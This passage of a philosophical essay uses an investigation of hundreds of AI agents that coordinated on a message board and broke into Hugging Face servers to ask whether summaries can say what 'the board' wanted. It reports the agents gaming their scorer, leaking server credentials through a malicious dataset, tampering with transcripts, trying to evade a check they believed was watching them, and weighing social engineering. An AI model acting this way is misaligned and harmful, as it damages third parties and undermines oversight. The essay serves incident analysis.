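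On 5 and 6 August, the investigators returned and ran the first eight sweeps on about 285 transcripts. They worked out the main kinds of message and the conventions that agents followed on the board, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They also found that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. In a random sample of messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the analysis agent could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and found six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

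OpenAI had chosen these 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection is suitable for studying how agents broke in, but it is likely to make the intrusion look like the main use of the board. For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI instead searched for agents that had used the board during the period. This search produced 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, and let the investigators see what an agent was doing when it wrote a message and what other agents did after reading it.

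According to Greenblatt, the investigators' understanding of what had happened and what the "collective" was aiming for changed greatly during these two days. They learned only then how the work on the board was divided into separate projects and how much of it a single agent had organised, and they reached a decent understanding of many of these points on the final day. They also learned that agents had tampered with small parts of at least 96 of the transcripts. The accepted aim of the attack also changed outside the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues ranked that motive below learning about the scorer, based on a tally of the reasons agents gave.

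They didn't repeat all their earlier analyses on the larger set. Some findings in the published report, including part of the evidence that agents knew they were doing something unintended, are based on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts from the earlier visits. The graphs and most of the other analysis use the full set.

The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing on the board and in the agents' reasoning, and the investigators first took it for a phase in one of the large collective projects. On their last visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The agent that started the board had named itself after its task, which involved a program called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer, and a later agent with the same task had taken a similar name. The word usually referred to this later agent, which had organised much of the work. Until that visit the investigators hadn't been sure that each name on the board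 belonged to one agent throughout. They became more confident once they had enough transcripts to trace nearly any message to its writer.

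## The view that the summary is only a convenience

Wijk and colleagues could trace nearly every message on the board to the agent that wrote it, but they still wrote about what "the board" had done. An individualist can easily explain this, since the investigators had six days, their readers had less, and one sentence about the board could replace thousands about single agents. On this view, the group terms only save time, because the log already contains everything such a sentence gets right.

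### Exchanging the summary for records

J.W.N. Watkins contrasted half-way explanations with rock-bottom ones, but his standard for a rock-bottom explanation is less demanding than the name suggests. *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (Lukes, 1968), a critique of the doctrine, quotes his definition at length. An explanation is rock-bottom when we can deduce the large-scale event from statements about the "dispositions, beliefs, resources and inter-relations of individuals". Since relations count, the explanation can include who read whose messages and who needed whose approval. It can also describe anonymous individuals with only typical beliefs and aims, so it doesn't have to name all 700 attackers. In the notes to his own paper, Watkins accepts that people often run into social obstacles, but he thinks these obstacles, physical things aside, consist of other people with their habits,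 loyalties and rivalries. He denies only that irreducible laws of society control people.

Jon Elster divided individualist explanation into steps. For the Hugging Face attack, the first step would be to explain an agent's beliefs and aims through causes such as its task, the messages it read and the training it shared with other agents. The next would be to use those beliefs and aims to explain why it uploaded a malicious dataset. The last would be to work out how hundreds of such acts added up to an attack.

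In *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, a discussion of Elster's work, Levine, Sober and Wright define methodological individualism as the claim that explanations using large-scale social concepts should in principle reduce to explanations about individuals. Nobody has to carry out the reduction every time. On this view, a reader could accept a collective-level summary in place of the full account because someone could, if asked, replace it with records of what particular agents did.

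Some of the claims about the board pass this test well. Take the sentence "The board adopted mailboxes." A mailbox was a folder where others could leave messages for one agent, and about 19,500 entries from the week of the attack used one. Wijk and colleagues followed the beginning of the practice through the records:

- On the evening of 9 July, an agent called AIC71C made a mailbox and announced it. Nobody ever wrote to it.
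- About five hours later, 23619E found the main list of messages too crowded and made a mailbox of its own, apparently without having seen the earlier one. Within minutes it tried to answer another agent, 23619B, in the same way, and discovered that 23619B had no mailbox.
- Some five hours after that, 23619B left a message in 23619E's mailbox. It later made one for itself.
- About eight hours after 23619E's invention, a further mailbox appeared. Seven minutes later, another agent looked inside it and decided to copy the idea. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators' sweep found.

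The list contains everything that was true in the short sentence. It also corrects the impression the sentence might give that the agents had discussed mailboxes and agreed to use them. This makes it a very good example for an individualist, although the investigators traced only the first few adoptions and inferred the later spread largely from counts.

### The cost of reading everything

Few sentences in a summary will be checked this way, because somebody has to read the transcripts. The earlier estimate of a billion words assumed one million tokens per transcript, which is probably too low. If the average were 3 million, a figure used here only for illustration, 1,300 transcripts would hold 3.9 billion tokens, or about 2.9 billion words at 0.75 words per token.

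| Reader | Speed | Time to read the log once |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 250 words a minute | About 195,000 hours |
| Analysis agents at the first visit's limit | 40 million tokens a minute | About 98 minutes |
| Analysis agents at the second visit's limit | 180 million tokens a minute | About 22 minutes |
| Analysis agents at the last visit's limit | 400 million tokens a minute | About 10 minutes |

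A person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century to read the log. About 3,250 people could finish in six ten-hour days, but each would have read only about 0.03% of it. To find out what had happened, they would have to write summaries for one another. The analysis agents have the same problem, since none of them can take in the whole log.

Whether a summary is needed depends on who has to understand the episode. A program that cuts off any agent using a stolen password can check one action at a time, without an account of the agents' goals. But someone at Hugging Face who wants to know why 700 agents broke in needs such an account. An individualist can accept all of this, because the need for a summary is a fact about readers.

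### What "the group wanted" could mean

Statements about agents' motives are harder to replace with log records than statements about mailboxes. Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining, around 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July, and tag each one with every reason it seemed to have for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
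|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators had no time to inspect these labels in detail, so small differences between the rows mean little. The labels overlap heavily, averaging 3.7 per agent. If the top two figures are right, at least 86 of the 100 agents had both reasons.

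The table fits the summative account of group attitudes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, Anthony Quinton (1975) held that talk of a group's attitude is shorthand for the fact that most members have it. In the account's simplest form, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. If the same rule covers wanting, then "the group wanted to learn about the scorer" means that most of the agents did, and doesn't imply that there is a group mind. The 97 tags support this claim about as well as barely checked labels can.

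The same rule makes other sentences false. "The agents attacked Hugging Face to help one another" was true of at most 21 agents, according to the tags. "The board ordered the attack" is hardly more accurate, because only a quarter of the agents seem to have joined on an assignment or as part of a division of labour. However, the tags cover only the reasons for joining the attack. The sweep for agents that helped others without a clear benefit to themselves found many examples, so an agent could join because of the scorer and still share what it found.

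The rule can also give the group more than one motive. By a simple majority, the group wanted information about the scorer, about solutions or records, and about infrastructure or credentials, so a writer who wants one motive for the headline has to choose. When an analysis agent did name a single main motive for each agent, it named interest in the scorer for about 60% of them and interest in solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might read another run's record to learn how the scorer had treated that run.

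The tally also does not separate agents that wanted the information for their own task from those that wanted it for everyone. This difference is essential to some accounts of group belief. Shokri, for example, requires most members to hold the belief in light of considerations about the group, and also to believe that most of the others do. Seven hundred agents that each wanted to pass their own test would satisfy the simple summative rule but might not satisfy Shokri's.

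A count also gives every agent the same weight. PHASEONE[big], which had organised much of the earlier work, had an unusual hope for the attack. It thought Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs, which would let the agents swap in easier ones. It sent other agents to look for a connection, but they found none, and it seems to have lost interest. If an agent like that had led the attack, its aim could have shaped what hundreds of others did but barely affected the count. An individualist can handle this by checking the records for who gave work to whom, but "most members wanted it" would then be a poor translation of "the group wanted it".

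### Gilbert's objection

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks it is a poor translation. In *Modelling Collective Belief* (Gilbert, 1987), she argues that our ordinary understanding of group belief fits a different model, joint acceptance. Roughly, a group believes something when its members have together accepted it as the group's view, whatever each of them thinks in private. She thinks group preferences work in a similar way.

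Suppose the three agents at the online shop agree, in messages to each other, to tell the owner that the refund test is obsolete, though only B believes it. On the summative account, the team doesn't hold this view, because two of its three members think otherwise. Yet if C tells the owner the next day that the test was fine, B can complain that C has gone back on their agreement. Conversely, all three might think the 06:00 deadline is unreasonable without ever mentioning it, and it would be odd to report that the team had taken a position on the deadline.

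During the attack, one agent found that it could send email from a sandbox the agents had broken into, and it considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. Unsure whether this was acceptable, it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The first agent noted the "Clear VETO" and sent nothing. A summary might report that the board ruled out emailing the owner. On the summative account, that claim would be unsupported because most agents may never have considered the question. One agent's objection was enough to rule it out because the agent that asked treated a veto as binding.

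Some defenders of the summative account reply that a committee in such cases has a policy about what to say rather than a belief. Townsend responds to this worry by revising Gilbert's account so that the members must be jointly committed to the claim *as true*. Aguisoul (2022), in *Group Belief*, observes that critics usually choose structured groups, such as committees and governments, as their examples instead of loose ones, such as the Finns, and argues that the summative analysis applies even to structured groups. The board was between the two. It had no membership list or constitution, but its agents recognised owners, holds and vetoes.

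More importantly for the convenience view, individualism doesn't depend on the summative account. Lukes separates the claim that statements about groups *mean* the same as statements about individuals from the claim that individuals explain what groups do. He argues that a statement about an army doesn't mean the same as any statement about its soldiers, although it is true only because other statements about soldiers are true. Similarly, "the board ruled out emailing the owner" needn't mean that most agents opposed it, but the records of two agents still explain why the email was never sent. Even joint acceptance is something members do towards one another, and a log can show it.

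Gilbert's objection therefore defeats the simplest way of replacing a summary with records, and it makes replacing it more work. Counting beliefs or motives isn't enough, because someone also has to find out which agents agreed to what and which of them treated the agreement as binding.

### A reader without limits

A reader who could hold the entire log in mind at once would not need group terms to save time. She would resemble the Martians Daniel Dennett imagined, who could predict human behaviour from physics alone. If she could explain everything about the attack without mentioning the group, then group terms would be a convenience for readers with less memory.

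She could start with the morning of 11 July, when the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Around 04:40, an agent called 38148c discovered that a malicious dataset could make a Hugging Face server return unrelated files. An agent called CURRENT reproduced the trick and posted it. A third, MARB051, dropped its own project, put out an alert and set up a place on the board for the new work. Hundreds of agents read these messages, and she knows what each one thought next. Her account treats the board only as a place where agents left messages.

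Lukes would probably question how individual this account is. He arranges descriptions of individuals on a scale from brain states to acts like cashing a cheque or voting, which make sense only where there are banks or elections. He also points out that identifying an act can be enough to explain it. A Martian who sees a man mark a piece of paper passed through iron bars understands the scene once someone tells him that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal slip.

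The unlimited reader would meet many acts of this kind. In one case, a team of agents had stored a modified practice program in a shared cache that only one of them, B, was supposed to write to. The program disappeared and B didn't answer. Another agent, D, had a copy. D weighed the single-writer rule against the harm of leaving the program missing, checked how long an agent had waited on an earlier occasion, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when no one vetoed it. B later returned and thanked D. Without words like "team", "rule" and "veto", it would be hard to explain why D waited before uploading its copy.

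Lukes argues that an individualist who bans such words rules out most of the explanations that people, including sociologists, ordinarily accept. If the individualist allows them, the doctrine is reduced to "a futile linguistic purism", because it would let us talk about the bank teller but not the bank.

An individualist can reply that the words may appear in an agent's thoughts without the group causing anything. The agents spent days trying to get around a check of their transcripts that OpenAI wasn't running. Their belief in the check, rather than the check itself, explains what they did. D's belief that it belonged to a team with a rule can explain D's caution in the same way. Unlike the imaginary check, the veto system often worked, but it worked because other agents also tended to respect it. Watkins would count that tendency among the agents' habits.

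The rule against making a group the subject of a sentence is also useful in an investigation. The excuse for one malicious code change was that "the board" had approved it, and a writer who follows the rule has to find out who gave that approval. This matters more in a report on an attack than in an ordinary conversation about banks.

Another reply is that even the unlimited reader has to select facts to answer a question. If someone asks why so many agents switched to Hugging Face that morning, reciting 3.9 billion tokens wouldn't answer the question. She would have to pick out the facts that made the difference, and the best choice might be a fact about the group. The sociologist Emile Durkheim expected this to be the normal case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* quotes him as saying that the cause of a social fact lies "among the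 social facts preceding it" and not in individual minds. He might have pointed to the state of the board before dawn, when hundreds of agents were already sharing their results.

The individualist answers that a reader can select facts and still explain what happened in terms of individual agents. She can leave out almost everything except 38148c's discovery, CURRENT's post and MARB051's alert. Since Watkins lets individuals remain anonymous, she can leave out the names too. She could then say briefly, still in terms of agents, that most agents on the board thought their tasks were impossible, wanted to know how the scorer worked, and read that there was now a way into a place where they might find out.

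This seems right but incomplete. It shows that a good answer need not treat the board as something with a mind, but the two short answers aren't equally good. If CURRENT hadn't reproduced the trick, one of the many other agents looking for a way in might well have done so, and the rush would have followed anyway. In that case the explanation doesn't need CURRENT's name, but it still needs how many agents had the same aim and how quickly one agent's discovery reached the rest. Watkins can call these facts about individuals and their relations. They are also facts about how the agents were arranged, and the unlimited reader would have to mention them even though she doesn't need to save time.

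## The view that the summary describes a real pattern

The view that collective-level summaries describe real patterns starts from the fact that even a reader with unlimited capacity would have to mention how many agents shared an aim and how quickly one agent's discovery reached the rest. On this view, "the board turned to attacking Hugging Face" describes a regularity that was in the log before anyone summarised it. It also implies that a reader who knew every line but never noticed the regularity would have missed something about the attack. The view needs a test for which patterns are real, because a patient summariser can find some regularity in almost anything.

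### Dennett's test

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) shows six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to form a row of five black squares, and adding random noise, more to some pictures than to others. Sending someone a picture by listing every dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If a picture has little noise, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that this method takes no fewer bits than listing every dot.

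Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He builds on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no description much shorter than itself. Whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on the reader's memory, so on this view a summary can be more than a convenience for the reader.

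How to treat the exceptions depends partly on the reader's interests. Dennett says we can list them all, report only how many there are, or ignore them. On the morning of 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose to over 90%. A summariser could list who joined and who didn't, write that over 90% of the agents took part, or write that the board attacked Hugging Face. All three describe the same pattern, but the second is only a few words longer than the third and shows roughly what share of the agents were exceptions.

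### One hundred agents for a day

Suppose that 100 agents work for 24 hours and that each of them chooses one of 8 tasks every hour. That makes 2,400 choices. It takes 3 bits to name one of 8 tasks, so the full listing takes 7,200 bits. Now suppose that each hour has a common task, and that 90% of the choices follow it. A shorter description gives the schedule and then the exceptions:

| Part of the description | Calculation | Bits |
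|---|---|---|
| The common task for each hour | 24 × 3 | 72 |
| Which of the 2,400 choices were exceptions | 2,400 × 0.469 | 1,125.6 |
| Which task each of the 240 exceptions was | 240 × 2.807 | 673.8 |
| Total | | 1,871.4 |

The figure 0.469 is the average number of bits needed per choice to record whether it is an exception, when one choice in ten is (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9). The figure 2.807 is log₂ 7, because an exception can be any of the seven other tasks. Recording all the exceptions takes about 1,799 bits, and the whole description is 26% as long as the listing. The description loses no information, so the schedule passes Dennett's test.

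A summary that keeps only the schedule needs 72 bits, or 1% of the original. It is lossy, so nobody can recover the full log from it, but it is right for 90% of the choices. That percentage counts every choice equally, though, and most investigators would want to know if the exceptions included the only agents who thought about warning a human.

Dennett's test also rejects patterns that a summariser reads into noise. If the 100 agents chose at random, the most popular task each hour would still have about 17 or 18 agents, compared with 12 or 13 in an even split. Someone could list the most popular task for each of the 24 hours and call the list the team's schedule. But this schedule and its exceptions would take slightly more than the 7,200 bits of the plain listing.

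The test does not automatically favour the group. Suppose instead that each agent has its own favourite task and chooses it 90% of the time, with the favourites spread evenly over the eight tasks. Listing the favourites takes 300 bits. The exceptions take as many bits as before, so the total is about 2,099 bits, or 29% of the original. This log has no common schedule, and the best short summary describes single agents.

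The example is easier than a real log because it comes with a list of eight tasks. In the Hugging Face investigation, an analysis agent first had to draw up the 56 kinds of work. A description can look short only because it relies on a long codebook. Dennett mentions someone who names the six pictures A to F and then sends just the letter "F". The system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, so some of the names are as long as the dot-by-dot listing.

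Millhouse (2021) instead proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the data as showing it. If the pattern is real, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. For instance, "count a message as part of the attack if it mentions Hugging Face's servers" is a short rule, even if it makes some mistakes. If the summariser has to decide afresh every hour what counts as part of the attack, much of the pattern may come from those decisions.

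Even a short, accurate schedule doesn't show why the agents kept to it. Dennett made another set of pictures by scattering dots around five centres, then repeatedly picking a small group of neighbouring dots and giving them all the colour of the majority. The results look much like the five squares, though he used no rule about tens. He thinks it can be rational to use the same simple description for both sets, even when we know different processes made them. Similarly, 100 agents may share a schedule because someone ordered it, because they copied each other, or because they all run on the same model and tend to make the same choices. The description is 1,871 bits long in each case, so telling these causes apart requires experiments or a record of who read what.

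### What the Martians miss

Dennett thinks that even Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles can miss something. In *True Believers*, he takes these Martians from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who suggested that if they can make such predictions, perhaps we have beliefs only in the eyes of observers as limited as we are.

Dennett imagines Martians who watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone and can predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But he could have moved them in countless other ways, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the market would have gone on just as it did. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern, however accurate their predictions are.

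The reader of the Hugging Face log has an advantage over the Martians, since she can read the agents' written aims and beliefs. But she could make a similar mistake about the group if she overlooked which agents could have been replaced without changing the outcome. The agent 38148c found the trick that started the rush to Hugging Face. If 200 agents were looking for a way in, and each had an independent 2% chance of finding this one within the hour, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Without 38148c, the chance for the remaining 199 would still be about 98%. An account that credits 38148c with the discovery is accurate, but if the real situation was anything like this, a reader might wrongly conclude that the attack depended on one agent's luck.

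Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit analysed explanations of this kind in *Program Explanation* (1990). A standard example is a sealed flask that cracks because the water in it is boiling. One particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling makes it almost certain that some molecule will hit hard enough. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the boiling "programs for" the crack because it ensures, or makes it very likely, that something will be there to cause it. The boiling isn't an extra force acting on the glass. Similarly, hundreds of agents with the same aim and a shared place to post results may have programmed for the rush, while 38148c and the agents who spread its trick directly caused it.

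An individualist can accept program explanations, since only the individuals' actions bring about the effect. An account of those actions explains how the rush came about, while a program explanation shows how easily it could have failed to happen. Blocking 38148c would do little to help Hugging Face prevent another attack if someone else would soon have found the same trick.

Dennett goes further and thinks that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a cause. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the lettering makes much less difference than changing what people take it to mean. So an explanation of the crowd should mention the sign's meaning, even though every customer also has a physical history. Researchers can test the real-pattern view in the same way, by varying the feature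 named in the summary, holding the rest as steady as possible, and seeing whether the outcome changes.

Nobody can run that test on a log that records a single episode. Some details hint that the attack was robust. If the estimated times are right, at least three agents made the same discovery before the agent whose announcement spread it. The eleven main coordinators had all stopped by early 12 July, but Hugging Face still had agents to shut out the next day. This suggests that the attack could continue without the coordinators, but not that it would have begun without them.

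However, the 98% depends on the agents' chances being independent. Agents that run on the same model may overlook the same things, so 200 of them could be little better than a few. Some agents may also have been hard to replace. PHASEONE[big] organised much of the earlier work on the board, and if no other agent would have taken on that role, a summary that leaves out its name omits an important cause.

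### Where to stop summarising

The parity argument is aimed at an individualist who accepts that there is a collective pattern but objects to writing that the board *wanted* something. It starts from the fact that "this agent wanted to learn how the scorer worked" is already a summary. Its nine words replace most of a transcript, and many of the transcripts are millions of tokens long. The transcript itself leaves out the vast number of arithmetical operations the model performs to produce each token. Anyone who accepts the sentence about the agent because it is short and useful for prediction needs a reason to reject "the board wanted to learn how the scorer worked", which is also short and also seems useful.

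One possible reason is that an agent has a single memory. This difference is real but a matter of degree. A transcript of several million tokens doesn't fit into the model's context window, so a long-running agent has to carry information forward in condensed form, such as notes to itself. The agents on the board also left notes that others relied on. Still, an agent usually has its own recent work in its context when it acts, while each agent on the board read only some of the others' messages. We should therefore expect an agent to be more consistent than the board.

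Individualists may also favor the agent-level description because the agent wrote its aim down. But agents also write about what "we" are trying to do, and a written aim may not be the one that produces the action. The individualist still has to compare how well the two descriptions predict behavior, and can't dismiss the collective one in advance as a mere summary.

The parity argument doesn't show that the board wanted anything, either. Someone who doubts that language models want anything at all can accept the parity and treat both sentences as shorthand. Dennett himself shows how easy it is to attribute wants to something. He described the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everybody already knew that, and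 he picked the beliefs and desires to fit.

A summariser who reads about the break-in and then writes that "the board wanted to break into Hugging Face" may be doing the same thing. Ascribing an aim is more informative if someone could have used it to predict what happened. By 10 July, most of the messages on the board were about fooling the scorer. A reader who knew this could have predicted that a new way to learn about the scorer would attract many agents, as it did the next morning. But she could have made the same prediction from "most of the agents want to know how the scorer works". The prediction's success is therefore evidence of a pattern in the agents' aims, but it doesn't show that the board had an aim of its own.

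There may also be more than one good description. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well over the years, but they differ in important cases, even over whether she will decide to kill herself. Each man treats his theory's failures as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which theory gives her real beliefs, because both patterns are real. He still thinks we can reject a theory whose defenders need ever more far-fetched stories to explain its failures.

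The attack on Hugging Face may allow two such descriptions. Most of the 100 agents in the investigators' tally seemed to want both information about the scorer and solutions or records of other runs, so a summary based on either motive would fit most of what these agents did. The real-pattern view can therefore support calling a summary a true description of the log, but not always the only one. McAllister raises a related problem about scientific data in general. If data show many patterns and the world contains far fewer phenomena, we need some way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon.

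### The traffic jam objection

A traffic jam can also be compressed into a short description. Instead of tracking hundreds of cars, a traffic reporter can say where the jam begins, where it ends and how fast it is moving. A jam can move backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards, so its movement isn't the movement of any car. It is a real pattern by Dennett's test, but nobody thinks it has beliefs.

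Dennett has a similar example in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, seems to crawl diagonally across the grid, though no square ever moves. Its shape and direction are enough to predict where it will be, and adding that it wants to go south-east wouldn't improve the prediction.

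The same grid could also hold a much larger arrangement, of roughly 10¹³ squares, that works as a computer and plays chess. An observer who worked out that it was playing chess could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, which is far easier than calculating trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps. Ascribing aims to this arrangement saves work that describing its shapes and movements would not, which isn't true of the jam or the glider.

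The objection therefore defeats any argument that infers directly from "this summary compresses the log" that "the group is an agent", but it doesn't weaken the claim that the pattern is real. A traffic jam is a good explanation for arriving late, and a better one than a list of the cars ahead. "The attack spread through the board within hours" might be a similar explanation, true of the group but not about what the group wanted.

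### What a group agent needs

In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit (2006) require more than a pattern for group agency. They think a group agent must be able to imitate the way an individual agent acts, which includes being rational in its judgements. A group's judgements can be irrational even when all its members are rational.

Suppose that the three agents at the online shop adopt a new rule. They may switch off a test only if it is out of date, no customer is affected, and a repair would miss the deadline. One night they disagree about a test:

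| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test out of date? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are all customers unaffected? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would a repair miss the deadline? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| So should the team switch it off? | No | No | No | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but if the team goes by the majority on every question, it accepts all three conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. It can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the conditions and drawing the conclusion from the results, but then it switches off the test, although all three agents think it shouldn't. If the agents hold the same opinions but vote only on whether to switch off the test, the team keeps it.

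List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgement on a question can't in general depend only on what its members think about that question. It has to depend on their whole sets of judgements across many questions. This problem for the summative account is different from the one Gilbert raised. An analysis agent that tallied opinions about the shop's test would find nobody in favour of switching it off, and might report that the team opposed switching it off on the night the team did so. To avoid this error, the agent would also have to find out how the team reaches its decisions.

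List and Pettit say their account keeps the individualist idea that there is nothing mysterious about group agency, since the members' judgements, taken as whole sets, still determine the group's. In later work they defended the stronger claims that facts about group agents can't readily be reduced to facts about individuals and can't be predicted from them. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) replies that neither claim follows from the gap between group and member attitudes. This seems right in the shop's case, since anyone who has the nine answers about the conditions and knows the voting rule can work out what the team will do. The gap shows that counting opinions isn't enough, but a complete log can contain much more than opinions.

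List extends the comparison to AI, suggesting that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, one that runs on social rather than electronic "hardware". A firm and a robot both take in information from several sources, and to work well they must revise their beliefs as new information arrives and stay rational as a whole. He is partly interested in whether such agents can bear responsibility. He also notes that researchers on multi-agent AI usually study how the agents interact and pay less attention to whether the whole system becomes an agent. If a group of AI agents did qualify as an agent, its social hardware would be made of electronic parts. List's three conditions for agency don't rule this out, but the group itself would have to meet them.

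The board had some of the necessary organisation. Agents posted the results of experiments where others could use them, handed out work, and respected vetoes. But a veto that stops one agent from sending an email doesn't make anyone check whether the board's conclusions fit together. And if each agent simply updated its own beliefs when the result of an experiment appeared on the board, this would look much like a group changing its mind.

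*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), a reply to List and Pettit, suggests that a looser arrangement is probably enough, in which the group's rationality and some of its members' habits influence each other systematically. ("Doxastic" means having to do with belief.) This would suit the board better than a voting rule, because many of its conventions spread by copying. But copying can preserve mistakes as well as correct them, and the agents' false belief about the scorer survived days of work on the problem. A rational agent can be wrong for that long, so the mistake doesn't rule out a group agent, but it isn't a sign that the group was good at correcting its beliefs.

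## The view that the summary imposes a story

A summary can fit a real pattern in the log and still contain sentences that nobody could have written at the time. The philosopher Arthur Danto made this point about history in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it all down at once. In 1618 the Chronicler couldn't write "The Thirty Years War began today", because nobody yet knew how long the fighting would last. Danto called this a narrative sentence, meaning one that describes an event by referring to a later one.

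A complete log of AI agents is close to an Ideal Chronicle, since it includes what the agents wrote while reasoning. If the three agents at the online shop go on to switch off 3,000 tests, it will become true that A's message in line 4 started the practice, even though line 4 hasn't changed and A was thinking about a single test. On the view that summaries impose a story, the summariser adds the beginnings, turning points and aims that make the logged events a story about a group.

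### Where the attack began

"The message that began the attack on Hugging Face" is also a narrative phrase, and it could refer to several messages. The agents communicated through Artifactory, the service they were supposed to download software packages from. The times below come from Wijk and colleagues and from OpenAI's technical report, published the same day.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | What a chronicler could record | What became true later |
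|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | An agent writes a file to Artifactory. | It is the earliest known file that agents wrote there before OpenAI rebuilt the service in July. |
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent in training leaves a note asking for a missing file. | It is the first post on an improvised message board. |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent that thinks its task is impossible asks for ideas. | It opens the main board used in the attack. |
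| 9 July, about 08:00 | The same agent finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and considers asking the board for credentials. | Its post starts the search for credentials. |
| 11 July, 03:12 | An agent prepares a data file that points to a server's own settings. | The file makes a Hugging Face server disclose its credentials. |

A writer could call any of these the beginning and support the choice from the records. The note of 12 May is a good starting point for explaining how agents came to use message boards, and the post of 9 July is a better one for explaining why they chose Hugging Face.

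Many entries in OpenAI's list of key events depend on hindsight, although the list looks like a chronicle because it gives a time for each one. For 03:12 on 11 July, OpenAI writes that agents are building a file that "will cause" Hugging Face's systems to return their secrets, which happened 86 minutes later. The hindsight is harmless here, since the agents built the file for that purpose.

The entry for 16:01 on 8 July is more doubtful. OpenAI records it as the first message that agents sent by creating a directory on the rebuilt service, and adds that they "establish a coordinated communication channel". Wijk and colleagues put the first such message at about 23:00. They found that its writer, PHASEONE10841, had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create directories. It was then looking for a way to get at code or other information, and thought only that a new directory might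 be useful. The times are close enough that OpenAI's entry may refer to one of these test directories, though neither report makes the connection. If so, OpenAI has described a test as the start of a communication channel, hours before the agent responsible thought of sending a message.

### Plots and intentions

In *History and Fiction as Modes of Comprehension* (1970), the philosopher Louis Mink wrote that "stories are not lived but told". He thought that the teller supplies the beginnings and endings. In a later essay he pointed out that anyone can merge two chronicles, or lists of dated events, into a longer one, but two stories with different beginnings and endings don't combine into a third. A model that has to merge summaries of different parts of a log faces this problem if each summary already has its own turning point.

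The historian Hayden White went further in *The Historical Text as Literary Artifact* (1974). He argued that historians can give the same events different plots, and that the facts alone don't determine which plot to use. His examples included the French Revolution, which Jules Michelet told as a romance and Alexis de Tocqueville as a tragedy.

The Hugging Face log would also support several plots, even if each used the same events and had every date correct. It could be a story about agents that escaped their isolation and took over another company's servers. It could be a story of failed research, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. Or it could be a farce, because the check they were trying to fool didn't exist.

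Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed how readily people supply intentions as well as plots. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), they made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They showed it to three groups of undergraduates:

- They asked 34 students simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described living beings, usually people.
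- They told 36 students to interpret the movements as the actions of persons and to answer questions about them. These students largely agreed that the large triangle was aggressive.
- They showed 44 students the film backwards. Most still saw human actions, but their interpretations varied more.

The first group is the most useful for thinking about summaries, because nobody asked those students to describe intentions. The second group's instructions were more like a prompt that asks a model to find group behaviour in a log. Heider and Simmel designed the movements, so the viewers weren't seeing purposes in random movement, but the shapes had no intentions. A viewer who noticed that one shape followed another was right about the pattern, but would go beyond it by adding that the first wanted to catch the second.

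A summariser doesn't have to guess an agent's aims in this way if the agent wrote them down. But no transcript records what "the board" was thinking, so anyone who writes about the board's aims has to infer them from the agents' messages and actions. This leaves more room for the tendency that Heider and Simmel found.

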